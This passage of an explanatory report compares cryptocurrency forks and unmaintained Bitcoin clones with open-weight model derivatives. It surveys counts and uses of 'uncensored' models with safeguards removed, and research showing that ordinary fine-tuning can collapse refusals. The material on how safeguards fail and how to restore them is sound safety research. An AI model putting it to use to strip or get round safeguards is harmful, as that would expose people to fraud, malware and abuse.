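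More forks followed, several of which tried to attract people with ordinary graphics cards, whom industrial mining had pushed out (Fortune, 2018). Bitcoin Cash itself split in November 2018, when supporters of Bitcoin SV left to build a chain with much larger blocks and fully traceable payments. Another group later tried to reserve 8 per cent of Bitcoin Cash's mining rewards for developers. Most users regarded this as a tax, and that group's chain practically disappeared.

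By May 2020, Schär had counted more than 40 coins from splits in Bitcoin and five from splits in Ethereum. He judged most of them economically irrelevant. At its peak in 2017, Bitcoin Cash made up more than 20 per cent of the combined market value of Bitcoin and its offshoots. By January 2025, its share had fallen to 0.33 per cent. Ethereum Classic made up 0.9 per cent of the combined value of Ethereum and Ethereum Classic.

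The chain with the original rules won in Bitcoin's case and lost in Ethereum's, so keeping the original rules doesn't explain which chain won. Kohn Faran and Granot observe that the chain most developers supported won both times, though they don't think this was the only cause. Once one coin is ahead, people have a reason to use it even if they prefer the principles behind the other.

### Copies that nobody looks after

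Many people who copy Bitcoin's code start a new, empty ledger instead of splitting the existing one. Litecoin began this way, so people who held bitcoins received no litecoins. These copies are closer to software forks than to chain splits, but a flaw in one can cost its users money.

*Attack of the Clones* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2022) studied 592 cryptocurrencies that had their own blockchain and public code. Nearly half had received no updates for six months. About two years later, 59.1 per cent had dropped off the main price-listing site, lost their code page or appeared on lists of dead coins and scams. Even among the coins whose developers updated them often, the figure was 38.3 per cent.

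The researchers then checked 510 of the coins for 11 flaws that Bitcoin had already repaired, and found at least one unrepaired in 80.6 per cent. More than half still had a flaw from 2013 that lets an attacker fill a computer's memory with fake transactions. When developers did repair a flaw, the median delay after Bitcoin's repair was 16 days, but a minority of repairs took years, which raised the average to 237.8 days.

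These figures are weaker evidence about forks than they appear, because they also cover many coins with no known link to Bitcoin. The researchers identified only 157 of the 510 coins as likely copies of it. Their method missed 35 of the 68 known Bitcoin descendants they tested it on, so the true number of copies is probably higher. About 52 per cent of the 157 disappeared or turned up on the lists, a slightly smaller share than in the whole group, so copying Bitcoin doesn't seem to have made a coin more likely to fail.

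The security check has limits too. The researchers could find the relevant code for only 11 of Bitcoin's 39 known flaws from the period. Several were in outside software that the coins used, and some coins may not have used it in a way that put anyone at risk. Frequent updates are also an unreliable sign of maintenance. The researchers found 22 frequently updated coins that were still at least 90 per cent identical to the original, and suspected that some developers were making pointless changes to look busy.

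They also read the code and plans of the 20 coins most similar to Bitcoin. Nine had made no meaningful technical change. In one of these, Acoin, the only difference they noticed was that somebody had replaced the word "bitcoin" with "acoin" in parts of the code. Another, Block Array, had promised a system for logistics firms, but its developers had only uploaded Bitcoin's files and added a description. Buyers apparently couldn't tell, since a coin's market value had no measurable connection with how well its developers maintained it.

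### How long repairs take to arrive

Larger and better-run coins were also slow to adopt patches. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2022) traced 47 Bitcoin patches, mostly security fixes, into Dash, Digibyte, Monacoin, Litecoin and Dogecoin. Developers often import changes in a way that overwrites the dates, so the study recovered them from an archive of GitHub activity.

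Most patches arrived months or years late. A fix for a flaw that let attackers delay the delivery of new blocks took 106 days to reach Dogecoin and about three years to reach Monacoin and Digibyte. The researchers conclude that only Litecoin consistently applied patches within a year, although elsewhere they give its usual delay as 100 to 500 days. Some developers seem to have imported Bitcoin's changes in batches on their own schedule, regardless of how urgent a particular fix was.

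The method can exaggerate a delay if developers wrote their own repair and imported Bitcoin's version later, because it would record only the later date. But in all five cases that the researchers checked against release notes, the real date fell within their estimates.

Delaying a fix is more dangerous once the flaw is public. In September 2017, Bitcoin's developers fixed a flaw that could let an attacker take over a user's computer, but they didn't disclose it until June 2019. Four of the five coins had the fix long before then. Dash's developers didn't add it until November 2019, so for about five months the flaw was public and Dash users had no update to fix it. Nobody is known to have exploited it. Andreina and colleagues want developers to warn the makers of forks privately before publishing a flaw.

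Developers who import code can import its flaws too. *BlockScope* (2022) examined 110 flaws that had spread from Bitcoin or Ethereum to their forks. Some were in the code when developers first copied it, and others came in when developers imported a new feature from the original but missed the later fix. All of these flaws were oversights, so they are at best a loose parallel to safeguards that someone deliberately removes from an AI model.

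### Whether splits bring in new people

Hu and Miller are more optimistic, and say that the Bitcoin Cash and Ethereum Classic splits brought in new people more than they divided the existing community. If so, splits might attract more people to a technology by offering a version they prefer. But Hu and Miller measured market values and trading, not the number of users.

Hu and Miller compared average market values in the 30 days before and after each split. Bitcoin's rose from $41.5 billion to $64.7 billion around the Bitcoin Cash split, even without counting the new coin. Metcalfe's law predicts a loss instead, but cryptocurrency prices were rising fast in 2017, as Hu and Miller acknowledge. When Bitcoin Cash split in 2018, the combined value of the two resulting coins was $4.7 billion, down from $8.8 billion before.

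Hu and Miller conclude that planned splits create wealth and forced ones, such as Ethereum's, do not. But in their own figures, the 2018 Bitcoin Cash split was planned and lost value, while Ethereum and Ethereum Classic together were worth about 15 per cent more after their split than Ethereum had been before. With so few splits and such volatile prices, it is hard to attribute either result to the split itself.

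Azouvi, Maller and Meiklejohn (2018) provide better evidence about people in *Egalitarian Society or Benevolent Dictatorship*. They looked at who contributed to the code and discussions of Bitcoin and Ethereum, and found little overlap with the communities of their forks. The forks may have attracted newcomers, or the old community may have split, with few people working on both sides.

### Steem and Hive

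The split between Steem and Hive is better documented, because researchers could follow individual accounts from one chain to the other. Steemit is a social network that pays people in cryptocurrency for popular posts and keeps its records on a blockchain called Steem. Steem's coin holders elect 20 "witnesses" who run the blockchain, so miners don't compete to do it.

In February 2020, Justin Sun, head of the blockchain company TRON, bought Steemit. The purchase gave him about 30 per cent of Steem's coins, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations that run on blockchains. Steemit's founder had set coins aside to pay for development, on the understanding that nobody would vote with them. The witnesses didn't trust Sun to respect this, so they froze the coins. With help from cryptocurrency exchanges, TRON then gathered enough votes to replace the witnesses and lift the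 freeze.

The defeated witnesses started Hive on 20 March 2020 with a copy of Steem's ledger. Ba, Dileo and colleagues (2024) followed the accounts until January 2021 in *Analyzing User Migration in Blockchain Online Social Networks*. Of the accounts still posting, voting or otherwise socialising on either network, 33 per cent had used Hive, as had 56 per cent of those still making payments. Steem's most popular application, the card game Splinterlands, also decided to move to Hive, according to BlockchainGamer.biz's *Top blockchain game Splinterlands is moving from Steem to Hive*.

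These percentages overstate how many people left for good, because Ba and colleagues counted anyone who took even one action on Hive, including people who kept using Steem. They also exclude the great majority of Steem's accounts, which were inactive on both chains. Still, Hive attracted a far larger share of Steem's community than Ethereum Classic did of Ethereum's mining power. Hive's users had a specific grievance and could take their posts, contacts and balances with them.

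Ba and colleagues also found that groups on the edge of the network were more likely to go to Hive, while people in groups that often paid each other tended to stay on Steem. The most committed members weren't necessarily the ones who left, though Hirschman had feared they might be.

When Hive's founders copied balances to the new network, they froze or confiscated the coins of those behind the takeover. They also made newly acquired votes take effect only after a delay, so that the community would have time to respond to another attempt. These changes protected the founders' control of the new network, but Ethereum Classic's supporters had rejected this kind of intervention four years earlier.

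## What people have made from open-weight models

People have published more than two million models on Hugging Face, and many are altered copies of other models. Judging by the copies' labels, their makers tend to narrow multilingual models to English and explain less about them than the original developers did. Models without safeguards make up less than 1 per cent of the site, but people have downloaded them tens of millions of times, and in tests they answered most harmful requests. Several teams have counted these unrestricted models, but none of their surveys includes a count of the models that communities have retuned to their own values.

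### Family trees

Laufer and colleagues studied the 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face. Each model has metadata that can give its languages, licence and task, and its maker can also name the model it came from. The researchers used these links to build family trees, with branches for fine-tuned models, adapters and compressed copies.

IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 models made directly from it, 13 are compressed copies and five are fine-tuned models. Only two of the fine-tuned models have descendants. In other model families, some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

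A large number of derivatives isn't good evidence that many communities have adapted a model. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, but a copy compressed to fit on a laptop counts as much as a new version for Basque speakers. FLUX.1-dev, the model with the most direct derivatives in Laufer and colleagues' data, generates images rather than text.

### Why siblings look alike

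Laufer and colleagues also measured how closely related models resemble each other. They treated each model's metadata as a short text and gave every term in it a weight, so that rare terms counted for more than common ones. For two models with lists of weights *a* and *b*, the similarity is:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The measure is 1 if both models have the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. A parent model with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings, so the researchers compared samples of pairs. They used only fine-tuned models because compressed copies and adapters rarely have descendants.

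Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, and siblings (models made from the same parent) resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Unrelated changes would produce the opposite pattern, because two siblings would differ by both makers' changes, while each would differ from the parent only by its own. The most likely explanation is that makers tend to change the same things in the same way. For example, if a parent lists ten languages and two people independently cut the list to English, their models match each other but not the parent.

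If most forks served different communities, forks of the same model should diverge. Basque and Wolof versions, for example, would usually have less in common with each other than with the original. Model families like this may well exist, but they are too few to affect the average.

Some of the resemblance probably comes from how Hugging Face works. For example, siblings share a tag naming their parent, which the parent itself doesn't have, and software fills in many descriptions automatically. The same pattern appeared in six versions of the comparison, three of which used the models' written descriptions instead of their metadata. That makes it fairly certain that makers describe their models alike, but it is weaker evidence that the models behave alike.

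### More English and shorter descriptions

The clearest common change is in the languages that models list. Models at the top of large families tend to list many languages, while their descendants list one or a few, and the one that remains is overwhelmingly English. Among models that list any language, more than 75 per cent include English, compared with 4.4 per cent for Chinese, the next most common. Chinese companies publish more and more models, but Laufer and colleagues found no comparable shift towards Chinese. They suggest the reason is the large market for English-language products.

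A shorter list of languages doesn't prove that a model has lost one. Somebody who retrains a multilingual model on English contracts will probably label it English, though it may still answer questions in French. The Basque project also specialised in a single language. The problem for supporters of pluralism is that most people who specialise a model have so far chosen English, which companies already serve best, even though published weights allow anyone to make a model for a neglected language.

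Model descriptions tend to get shorter from parent to child, just as licence terms tend to get looser. On Hugging Face, these descriptions are called model cards, and makers can use them to explain what a model is for and what could go wrong. A parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". A short card may be enough for a compressed copy, since the original's card still applies, but it often leaves users of a retrained model unsure what has changed.

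Metadata can't show a model's values. Hugging Face's labels cover language, licence and task, but not a model's politics, its manners or the requests it refuses, so a model for a Catholic school and one for a cannabis shop could have identical labels. The family trees also miss any model whose maker didn't name its parent, so someone could change a model's politics without leaving a trace in the data.

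The alternative, questioning the models directly, is slow. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) allow at least ten minutes just to install one model. At that rate, one computer would need about 35 years to install all 1.86 million.

### Counting models without safeguards

Models with their safeguards removed are easier to find, because their makers usually advertise the removal. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "unrestricted" and "jailbreak" in models' names, tags and descriptions. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with each repository usually containing one model.

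The search terms also included "roleplay". Many people use language models to play characters in stories or games, and a model made for this may still have all its safeguards. So some of the 8,608 models probably have safeguards. The search would also have missed unrestricted models labeled with other terms.

Lin and colleagues looked for uncensored models by tracing what each model was made from. A model trained on a collection of harmful text, or built from a model known to be uncensored, is probably uncensored too. They began with 1,218 models that they had already labelled as uncensored. A program then used the links between 17,104 models and their training data to label the rest, and it identified 11,598 as uncensored. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 of these and confirmed that all were uncensored.

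Their total is larger partly because they counted different things. Compressed copies make up 74.5 per cent of it. Without them, the total is about 2,950, close to the 3,471 original models that 10a Labs counted. It also includes models that never had safeguards to remove, such as an early version of Mistral 7B, which has the most downloads on the list, at nearly 20 million. The list of uncensored models also includes R1 1776, whose makers at Perplexity set out to retune its values so that it would discuss Chinese politics. It has the second-highest number of likes.

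In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. The total number of models on the site nearly doubled in 2025, so the altered ones have probably become a larger share. But the total number of unrestricted models has probably grown less than tenfold, because the method was still fairly new in 2024 and some of the people using it now might otherwise have used an older one.

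Easier tools have contributed to the spread of altered models. The creator of one free tool reports that people have used it to make more than 3,500 variants, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to the law firm Akerman's summary of a Financial Times investigation from the same month. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that the co-founder of Alice, an AI security company that took part in the investigation, had already given similar figures, warning of thousands of altered models and millions of downloads.

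| Count | Date of data | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 8,608 (Sokhansanj) | September 2025 | Repositories that match a list of words, including "roleplay" |
| 11,598 (Lin and colleagues) | 2025 | Models that seem to lack safeguards, including compressed copies and some that never had any |
| 3,471 (10a Labs) | 2026 | Original uncensored models |
| Over 6,000 (NPR) | May 2026 | Models altered by one method |
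| Over 3,500 (Akerman) | May 2026 | Variants made with one tool, according to its creator |

The groups overlap, so adding the numbers together would count many models several times.

### How often the altered models comply

Sokhansanj also tested whether the models behave as their names suggest, using 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. Each received 50 requests on topics such as fraud, drug-making, racist hiring and disinformation. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified each answer by whether it complied, at least in part. Its classifications matched Sokhansanj's on about 99 per cent of a sample of 300 answers.

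The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. One unmodified model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, complied with 39 per cent, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent. One of the largest differences was for harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people. The unmodified models provided almost none of these, and the modified ones complied with more than 75 per cent of the requests. The difference was smallest for requests involving prejudice. Larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones, so a person with an ordinary gaming computer can run a model that refuses very little.

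Sokhansanj included some requests because they might break Chinese rules on speech, such as one for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Few people outside China would call writing such a poem a safety failure. Unmodified models already complied fairly readily with some of these requests, so their average looks worse than it would on a list of serious crimes.

The choice of models also limits how widely the result applies. Sokhansanj took the leading candidate from each family, favouring large and recent models. Of the 20 chosen, 18 had "uncensored" or the name of a common removal method in their titles, and none had "roleplay". The 80 per cent figure is therefore a good guide to models that advertise having no refusals, but not to all 8,608 models.

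Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with different requests. Their uncensored models answered 69 per cent of them, compared with 23 per cent for ordinary models. For malware requests, the figures were 89 and 30 per cent. Both studies measured how often models answered, but neither tested whether the instructions worked, so some of the answers may have been wrong.

### Share, downloads and harm

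Hugging Face had just over two million models when Sokhansanj finished collecting data, so the 8,608 unrestricted models were about 0.4 per cent of the total. But the two million include models for images, speech and many other purposes, whereas Sokhansanj counted only models that generate text. About half of the models on the site also have fewer than 200 downloads, according to Hugging Face. Unrestricted models must therefore make up more than 0.4 per cent of the language models that people use, though it is unclear how much more.

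Downloads are a better measure of demand. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million for the whole group, with figures missing for almost a tenth of the models. By comparison, one ordinary model, a mid-sized Qwen from Alibaba, had 38.4 million. Five accounts received 60.6 per cent of the downloads of unrestricted models, and 20 received 85.8 per cent. (The study's abstract gives the first figure for "the top 5%" of providers, but the text shows that it is for the top five.) Most of the suppliers seem to be individuals or small teams, and the largest, apparently one person, hosts nearly a fifth of the models.

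However, a download isn't a user. If somebody moves to a new computer and downloads a model again, it counts twice. Companies' software also downloads old models automatically during routine tests, without anyone using them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* corrects for this by counting at most one download per person per day, and for many purposes it ignores models more than a year old. It found that 2,875 models, about 0.15 per cent of those on the site, account for 49.6 per cent of downloads. (Hugging Face's post gives the same share to only 200 models. It may have misread the study, which took the top 200 for each week over five years.)

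Download counts can also understate use, because a website can download a model once and then serve it to thousands of people. Sokhansanj thinks this is uncommon for unrestricted models, because only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large service that runs models for other companies, was unrestricted. But small specialist sites also serve such models. Muah.AI, a sexual role-play service, has more than 14,000 active users, and Lin and colleagues traced two of its models to uncensored ones on Hugging Face.

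Neither measure is a good guide to harm, which depends on who has the model, what they ask for and whether they could have got the same help elsewhere. A million people writing erotic fiction might hurt nobody, while one competent attacker could do serious damage with a model that hardly anyone else has downloaded. Harm also depends on the model's abilities, but an altered copy of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found in September 2026 to have strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards, counts the same as an altered copy of a much weaker model from 2023.

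### What people use unrestricted models for

Nobody can watch people use a model on their own computers, so the evidence comes mostly from people who advertise what they are doing.

Lin and colleagues searched directories of AI websites and found 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They identified the models behind 65 of these sites, and 52 of those 65 used at least one uncensored open model. Sexual role-play was the most common service, on 37 sites. Fifteen offered uncensored chat, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered sexual stories. Some sites offered more than one of these.

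By contrast, most of the 229 applications using uncensored models that the researchers found on GitHub did harmless jobs, like processing documents or running a voice assistant. They classed only 14 as malicious, all for sexual role-play or stories.

Lin and colleagues considered 57 of the 281 websites and GitHub applications malicious, or about 20 per cent. This is close to the quarter that 10a Labs found, but the label covers very different things. Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play as malicious even when it involves only adults. Only ten of the 281 offered hacking or malicious code, and at least one of those belongs to a company that specialises in cybersecurity models, so some of its customers may be testing systems with permission.

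Sexual services can do serious harm too. According to reports that Lin and colleagues cite, Muah.AI has offered role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service bans such prompts and has begun to remove them, but some users disguise their requests.

The researchers also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users mostly taught beginners to set up their own. That is few, but the search relied on the names of known models and would have missed sellers who didn't mention one. The lessons may matter more than the sales, because someone who learns to run a model at home no longer needs a forum.

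NPR also reported that a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted an AI to make scam calls was advised to use a tool that removes refusals, and that several people on X said they had used altered models to make pornography. These accounts show that some people want unrestricted models for crime or for things that ordinary chatbots refuse, but not that anyone completed a fraud or an attack with one.

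The evidence of legitimate use also has gaps. The best evidence is a count of harmless applications on GitHub, but many of these might have worked just as well with an ordinary model, since a tool that summarises documents rarely needs to answer dangerous questions. Security work is a stronger case for removing safeguards. Gizmodo describes a startup in Palo Alto that sells a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards, for jobs such as red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company evidently expects enough customers to make this worthwhile. An expert also described to NPR simulations of terrorist attacks that police may run, but nobody has measured how often they do.

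Researchers also need unrestricted models, if only to study them, as both Sokhansanj and Lin's team have done. Some makers are trying to help professionals whose questions ordinary models may refuse. Lin and colleagues found 390 uncensored models for medical advice or anatomy and 807 for unrestricted coding. Their table lists both groups under "malicious functionalities", so a reader who saw only the totals would think a model for anatomy students was malicious.

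### National, language and community versions

According to Hugging Face's 2026 post, communities often form around a language or a specialist field, and they may keep using and building on each other's models even when those models have few downloads. The post also describes national projects. In 2025, South Korea chose five organisations, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to build competitive Korean models, and in February 2026 three South Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once. Switzerland and the European Union have funded similar work.

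The post adds that models are used mostly in the region where they were developed, and that developers often look for models that best represent their languages. Hugging Face has an interest in making open models look popular, but it also has the best data on who downloads them. If it is right, there is demand for local models. But many of these may not be forks. A country can train its own model from scratch, as Sweden did with GPT-SW3, and Hugging Face doesn't separate such models from adapted ones.

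Download figures by country don't show what people made from the models either. *Economies of Open Intelligence* looked at models released between August 2024 and August 2025. Chinese developers received 17.1 per cent of downloads, American developers 15.8 per cent, British 3.6 per cent, Indian 3.4 per cent and French 1.0 per cent. No other country reached half a per cent. More than half went to individuals without a known affiliation or to international and online groups. An individual with no listed country could be building a Welsh-language model or compressing Qwen to run on laptops.

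The results also depend on who gets credit for a fork. If someone in Nairobi retrains a Chinese model on Swahili, a researcher can credit the downloads to that person, to measure who is adapting models, or to the Chinese company, to measure whose models people depend on.

For individual versions, the evidence of use is mostly small tests:

| Version | What its makers changed | What is known about its users |
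|---|---|---|
| Basque version of Llama 3.1 | Language | About 1,680 speakers compared its answers with other models' |
| Orange's Wolof models | Language | About 23 million people speak Wolof |
| Aarau hospital's version of Mixtral | Ability to draft discharge notes | Four doctors tried to tell its notes from human ones |
| R1 1776 | Political refusals | 2,167 likes on Hugging Face, and Perplexity also offered it online |
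| Chatbots from *Community Models* | Instructions, with the weights left alone | Three communities wrote constitutions but then made little use of the chatbots |

People have also made models for Yiddish, Estonian, Kazakh and Setswana. Such a model can be successful with few users. A few thousand regular users could be a large part of a small language community, though that number is tiny on a site where popular models have tens of millions of downloads. It would help to know what share of a community uses its model and whether they keep using it, but download counts don't show either.

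A model's language is also a poor guide to its values. A Basque model may express much the same opinions as the American model it came from, and an English-only model may produce very unusual political views. R1 1776 is the only version in the table whose makers mainly aimed to change what the model says about politics.

Nobody can tell from these surveys how many value-retuned models exist. Laufer and colleagues had no label for values, Sokhansanj was looking for missing safeguards, as were Lin and colleagues, and Hugging Face groups models mainly by developer and country. People who remove safeguards tend to use the same few words in their models' titles, so a simple search finds thousands of them, but no equivalent word identifies models that somebody has made more Catholic, more socialist or more polite. The surveys have found far more unrestricted models than retuned ones, but this may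 only be because researchers knew how to search for the unrestricted ones.

A full count would also include models that few people would welcome. Lin and colleagues describe a program called HitlerGPT, whose maker retrained a small open model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. HitlerGPT answered almost all of 192 racist or otherwise hateful prompts, while two ordinary models refused more than 90 per cent of them. The original model was already uncensored, so the maker didn't need to remove any safeguards, and the added values alone made it worse.

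## Whether values can be retuned while safeguards stay in place

The case for variation within fixed limits depends on a model still refusing everything it refused before, even after a well-meaning community trains it on its own norms. This sometimes happens, but nobody should count on it without testing the model. Ordinary training on harmless data has often weakened refusals, sometimes drastically, and training on good values can do so too. Some precautions that take relatively few resources prevent or repair much of the damage.

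### Harmless training, weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned in the title of a paper that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". They found that retraining a model on a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers could weaken its safeguards, according to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025).

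Researchers usually measure the damage by sending a model a set of harmful requests and counting the unsafe answers:

harmful answer rate = unsafe answers / harmful requests

Most papers call this the attack success rate, even when the training data are harmless and no attack is involved. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that training on clean data raised a model's rate from 11.7 to 21.3 per cent.

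Training a model as an agent that carries out tasks with tools has a similar effect. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on code raised its success rate on harmful tasks by 28 per cent and cut its refusals by 17 per cent. Gemini is a closed model, so the problem isn't limited to models with open weights.

The largest losses are in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, where Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary instructions and answers. They compared training that could change every weight with training that only produced an adapter. Hsiung and colleagues built their own safety-trained versions of Meta's older Llama 2, so they knew exactly which safety data had gone in, and then trained them to summarise chat messages.

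| Model and later training | Harmful answer rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, chat summaries (Hsiung and colleagues) | 3.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat summaries (Hsiung and colleagues) | 9.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights, 100 examples (Guo and colleagues) | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapter, 100 examples (Guo and colleagues) | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapter, 5,000 examples (Guo and colleagues) | 6.2% | 44.8% |
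| Qwen2.5 7B, adapter, 5,000 examples (Guo and colleagues) | 7.3% | 9.1% |

The training method seems to matter at least as much as the training data. The worst figure comes from training that also damaged much else. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after 100 examples, and to 28.0 per cent after 5,000, barely better than guessing among four answers. A community would probably notice that and discard the model. It could more easily miss the effect of training with the adapter, where 5,000 examples left Llama's knowledge score at 65.3 per cent but raised its harmful answer rate to 44.8 per cent. Qwen hardly changed under the same training, and it is unclear why.

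Extra safety training beforehand didn't reliably solve the problem. Training Llama on 256 more safety examples reduced its harmful answer rate to zero, but after adapter training on 5,000 ordinary examples, the rate rose to 58.8 per cent, higher than without the extra safety training. With about 10,000 safety examples, it was 31.2 per cent. So a model with a perfect score on a safety test can lose its safeguards more easily than one that fails a few questions.

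### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation is that particular training examples pull the weights in a direction that conflicts with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the examples that conflicted least. The rate of harmful answers still rose to between 53 and 67 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for random examples, so most of the loss happened even with carefully chosen examples.

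Guo and colleagues think that safety training mostly changes what a model does with a harmful request, and leaves the model's internal representation of harm in place. To check, they compared how strongly a model favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a helpful answer:

refusal margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

If the margin is positive, the model is about to refuse. In the retrained model, the score for refusal words still rose as a request passed through its layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and further. Copying the safety-trained model's internal state at the last layer into the retrained model restored 96.9 per cent of the lost margin.

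Refusing also seems to depend on a narrower set of weights than general abilities do. After a model was trained on 100 harmless examples, its refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in part of the last layer, but its answers to science questions became only about 1.2 times as sensitive. The same small change to the weights can therefore disrupt a model's refusals while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

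If the model still represents harm internally, restoring its refusals should take little training. Ten safety examples brought the harmful answer rate back to zero after the 100-example run, and 50 did so after the 5,000-example run. Starting each reply with an apology cut one version's rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent without any training. Guo and colleagues tested only two mid-sized models, in English, so results may differ for larger models and other languages.

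Hsiung and colleagues looked at the safety data instead. They suspected that safeguards break more easily when later training resembles the examples used to build the safeguards. They measured this resemblance with the same formula Laufer and colleagues used for model descriptions, but applied it to the internal state each example produced in a model. They then built safeguards from either the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later task or the 5,000 least similar.

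After training on chat summaries, the Llama 2 13B model whose safety data was similar to them answered 80.3 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 70.0 per cent for the model with dissimilar safety data. The paper's abstract highlights this gap of 10.3 points. But the 13B models with dissimilar data were already about six points safer on average before the later training. The 7B models started almost level, and their gaps were only three points for chat summaries and five for general instructions. In one comparison, which used deliberately harmful training data, the model with similar safety data was slightly safer.

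The amount of safety data made a bigger difference. With all 7,774 safety examples, the 13B model's rate after the same training was 53.3 per cent.

If similarity to safety data matters, a community's own material could be riskier than chat summaries. Norms about sex, violence or drugs cover many of the same subjects as safety data, and a community would probably write them in the same question-and-answer format. Hsiung and colleagues didn't test this kind of material.

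### Training on values

A community that teaches a model good values may still make it less safe. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) found that training models to express chosen values, even positive or neutral ones, can reduce safety and increase anthropomorphism, a tendency to come across as human.

Other values make a model safer. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) studied models that play characters, some of which lead them to give harmful answers. Training on answers that reflected global citizenship lowered a harmfulness score by 0.152 in Qwen3 8B and by 0.371 in Qwen3 14B. The models also stayed fairly faithful to their characters, with fidelity scores above 0.63. A model that ignored its character was safer still. Global citizenship overlaps considerably with what safety training already teaches, so the result may not carry over to a community with very different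 priorities.

Some communities also have a good reason to change a model's refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared models' answers to sensitive cultural questions with the answers implied by their internal probabilities. In 19 of 23 safety-trained models, the implied answers were more accurate. The study concludes that safety training suppresses this cultural knowledge without erasing it. To recover it, a community has to loosen refusals on some sensitive subjects while keeping them on others, which is harder than leaving all refusals unchanged.

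### Models trained on different groups' ratings

The most detailed experiment on plural values is by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, and showed each of them five answers to questions about gender. The answers came from an unrestricted language model, which the researchers sometimes told to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone who promotes equality.

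Participants rated each answer from 1 to 5 for toxicity (rude, threatening or disrespectful language), emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. People who saw the same answer disagreed about 85 per cent of the time. About a fifth of the answers rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic.

Some of the disagreement followed group lines. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower than women's. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27 per cent above liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44 per cent above White participants'. (The paper describes these as differences in the ratings themselves, which exaggerates them, and its abstract gives 27.9 per cent for conservatives, a figure that belongs to sensitivity.)

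The researchers then retrained seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, in four experiments. Most of the training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works from pairs of answers to the same question. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(*s*(higher-rated answer) − *s*(lower-rated answer))

Here *s* is the logarithm of the ratio of the retrained model's probability of giving that answer to the original model's, and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the model shifts towards the answer people rated higher. The fourth experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers and learns from how each scores relative to the rest.

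OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored the results for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. On a sample of 50 answers, its scores agreed with those of two human experts about 85 per cent of the time.

| What the researchers varied | Versions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ratings | Women instead of men | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| | Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
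| | White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Rating scale | Five, three or two points | Toxicity fell by 0.242, 0.225 or 0.198 |
| Handling of disagreement | Every rating kept | Toxicity fell by 0.242 |
| | Average rating | 0.229 |
| | Majority vote | 0.158 |
| | One rater picked at random | 0.146 |
| | Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |
| Training method, for both goals at once | DPO | Toxicity fell by 0.159, emotional awareness rose by 0.084 |
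| | GRPO | Toxicity fell by 0.020, emotional awareness rose by 0.029 |

How the researchers used the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they were. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than taking a majority vote did. A majority vote leaves fewer examples to learn from, and requiring unanimity leaves fewer still, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because averaging also gives one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating. A majority vote also discards information about how strongly the minority felt.

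Ali and colleagues conclude that including more views made the models safer. The clearest trade-off was between reducing toxicity and increasing emotional awareness. Training only against toxicity lowered it by 0.243, and adding emotional awareness as a second goal reduced that improvement by about a third. Training for emotional awareness alone still lowered toxicity by about 0.15.

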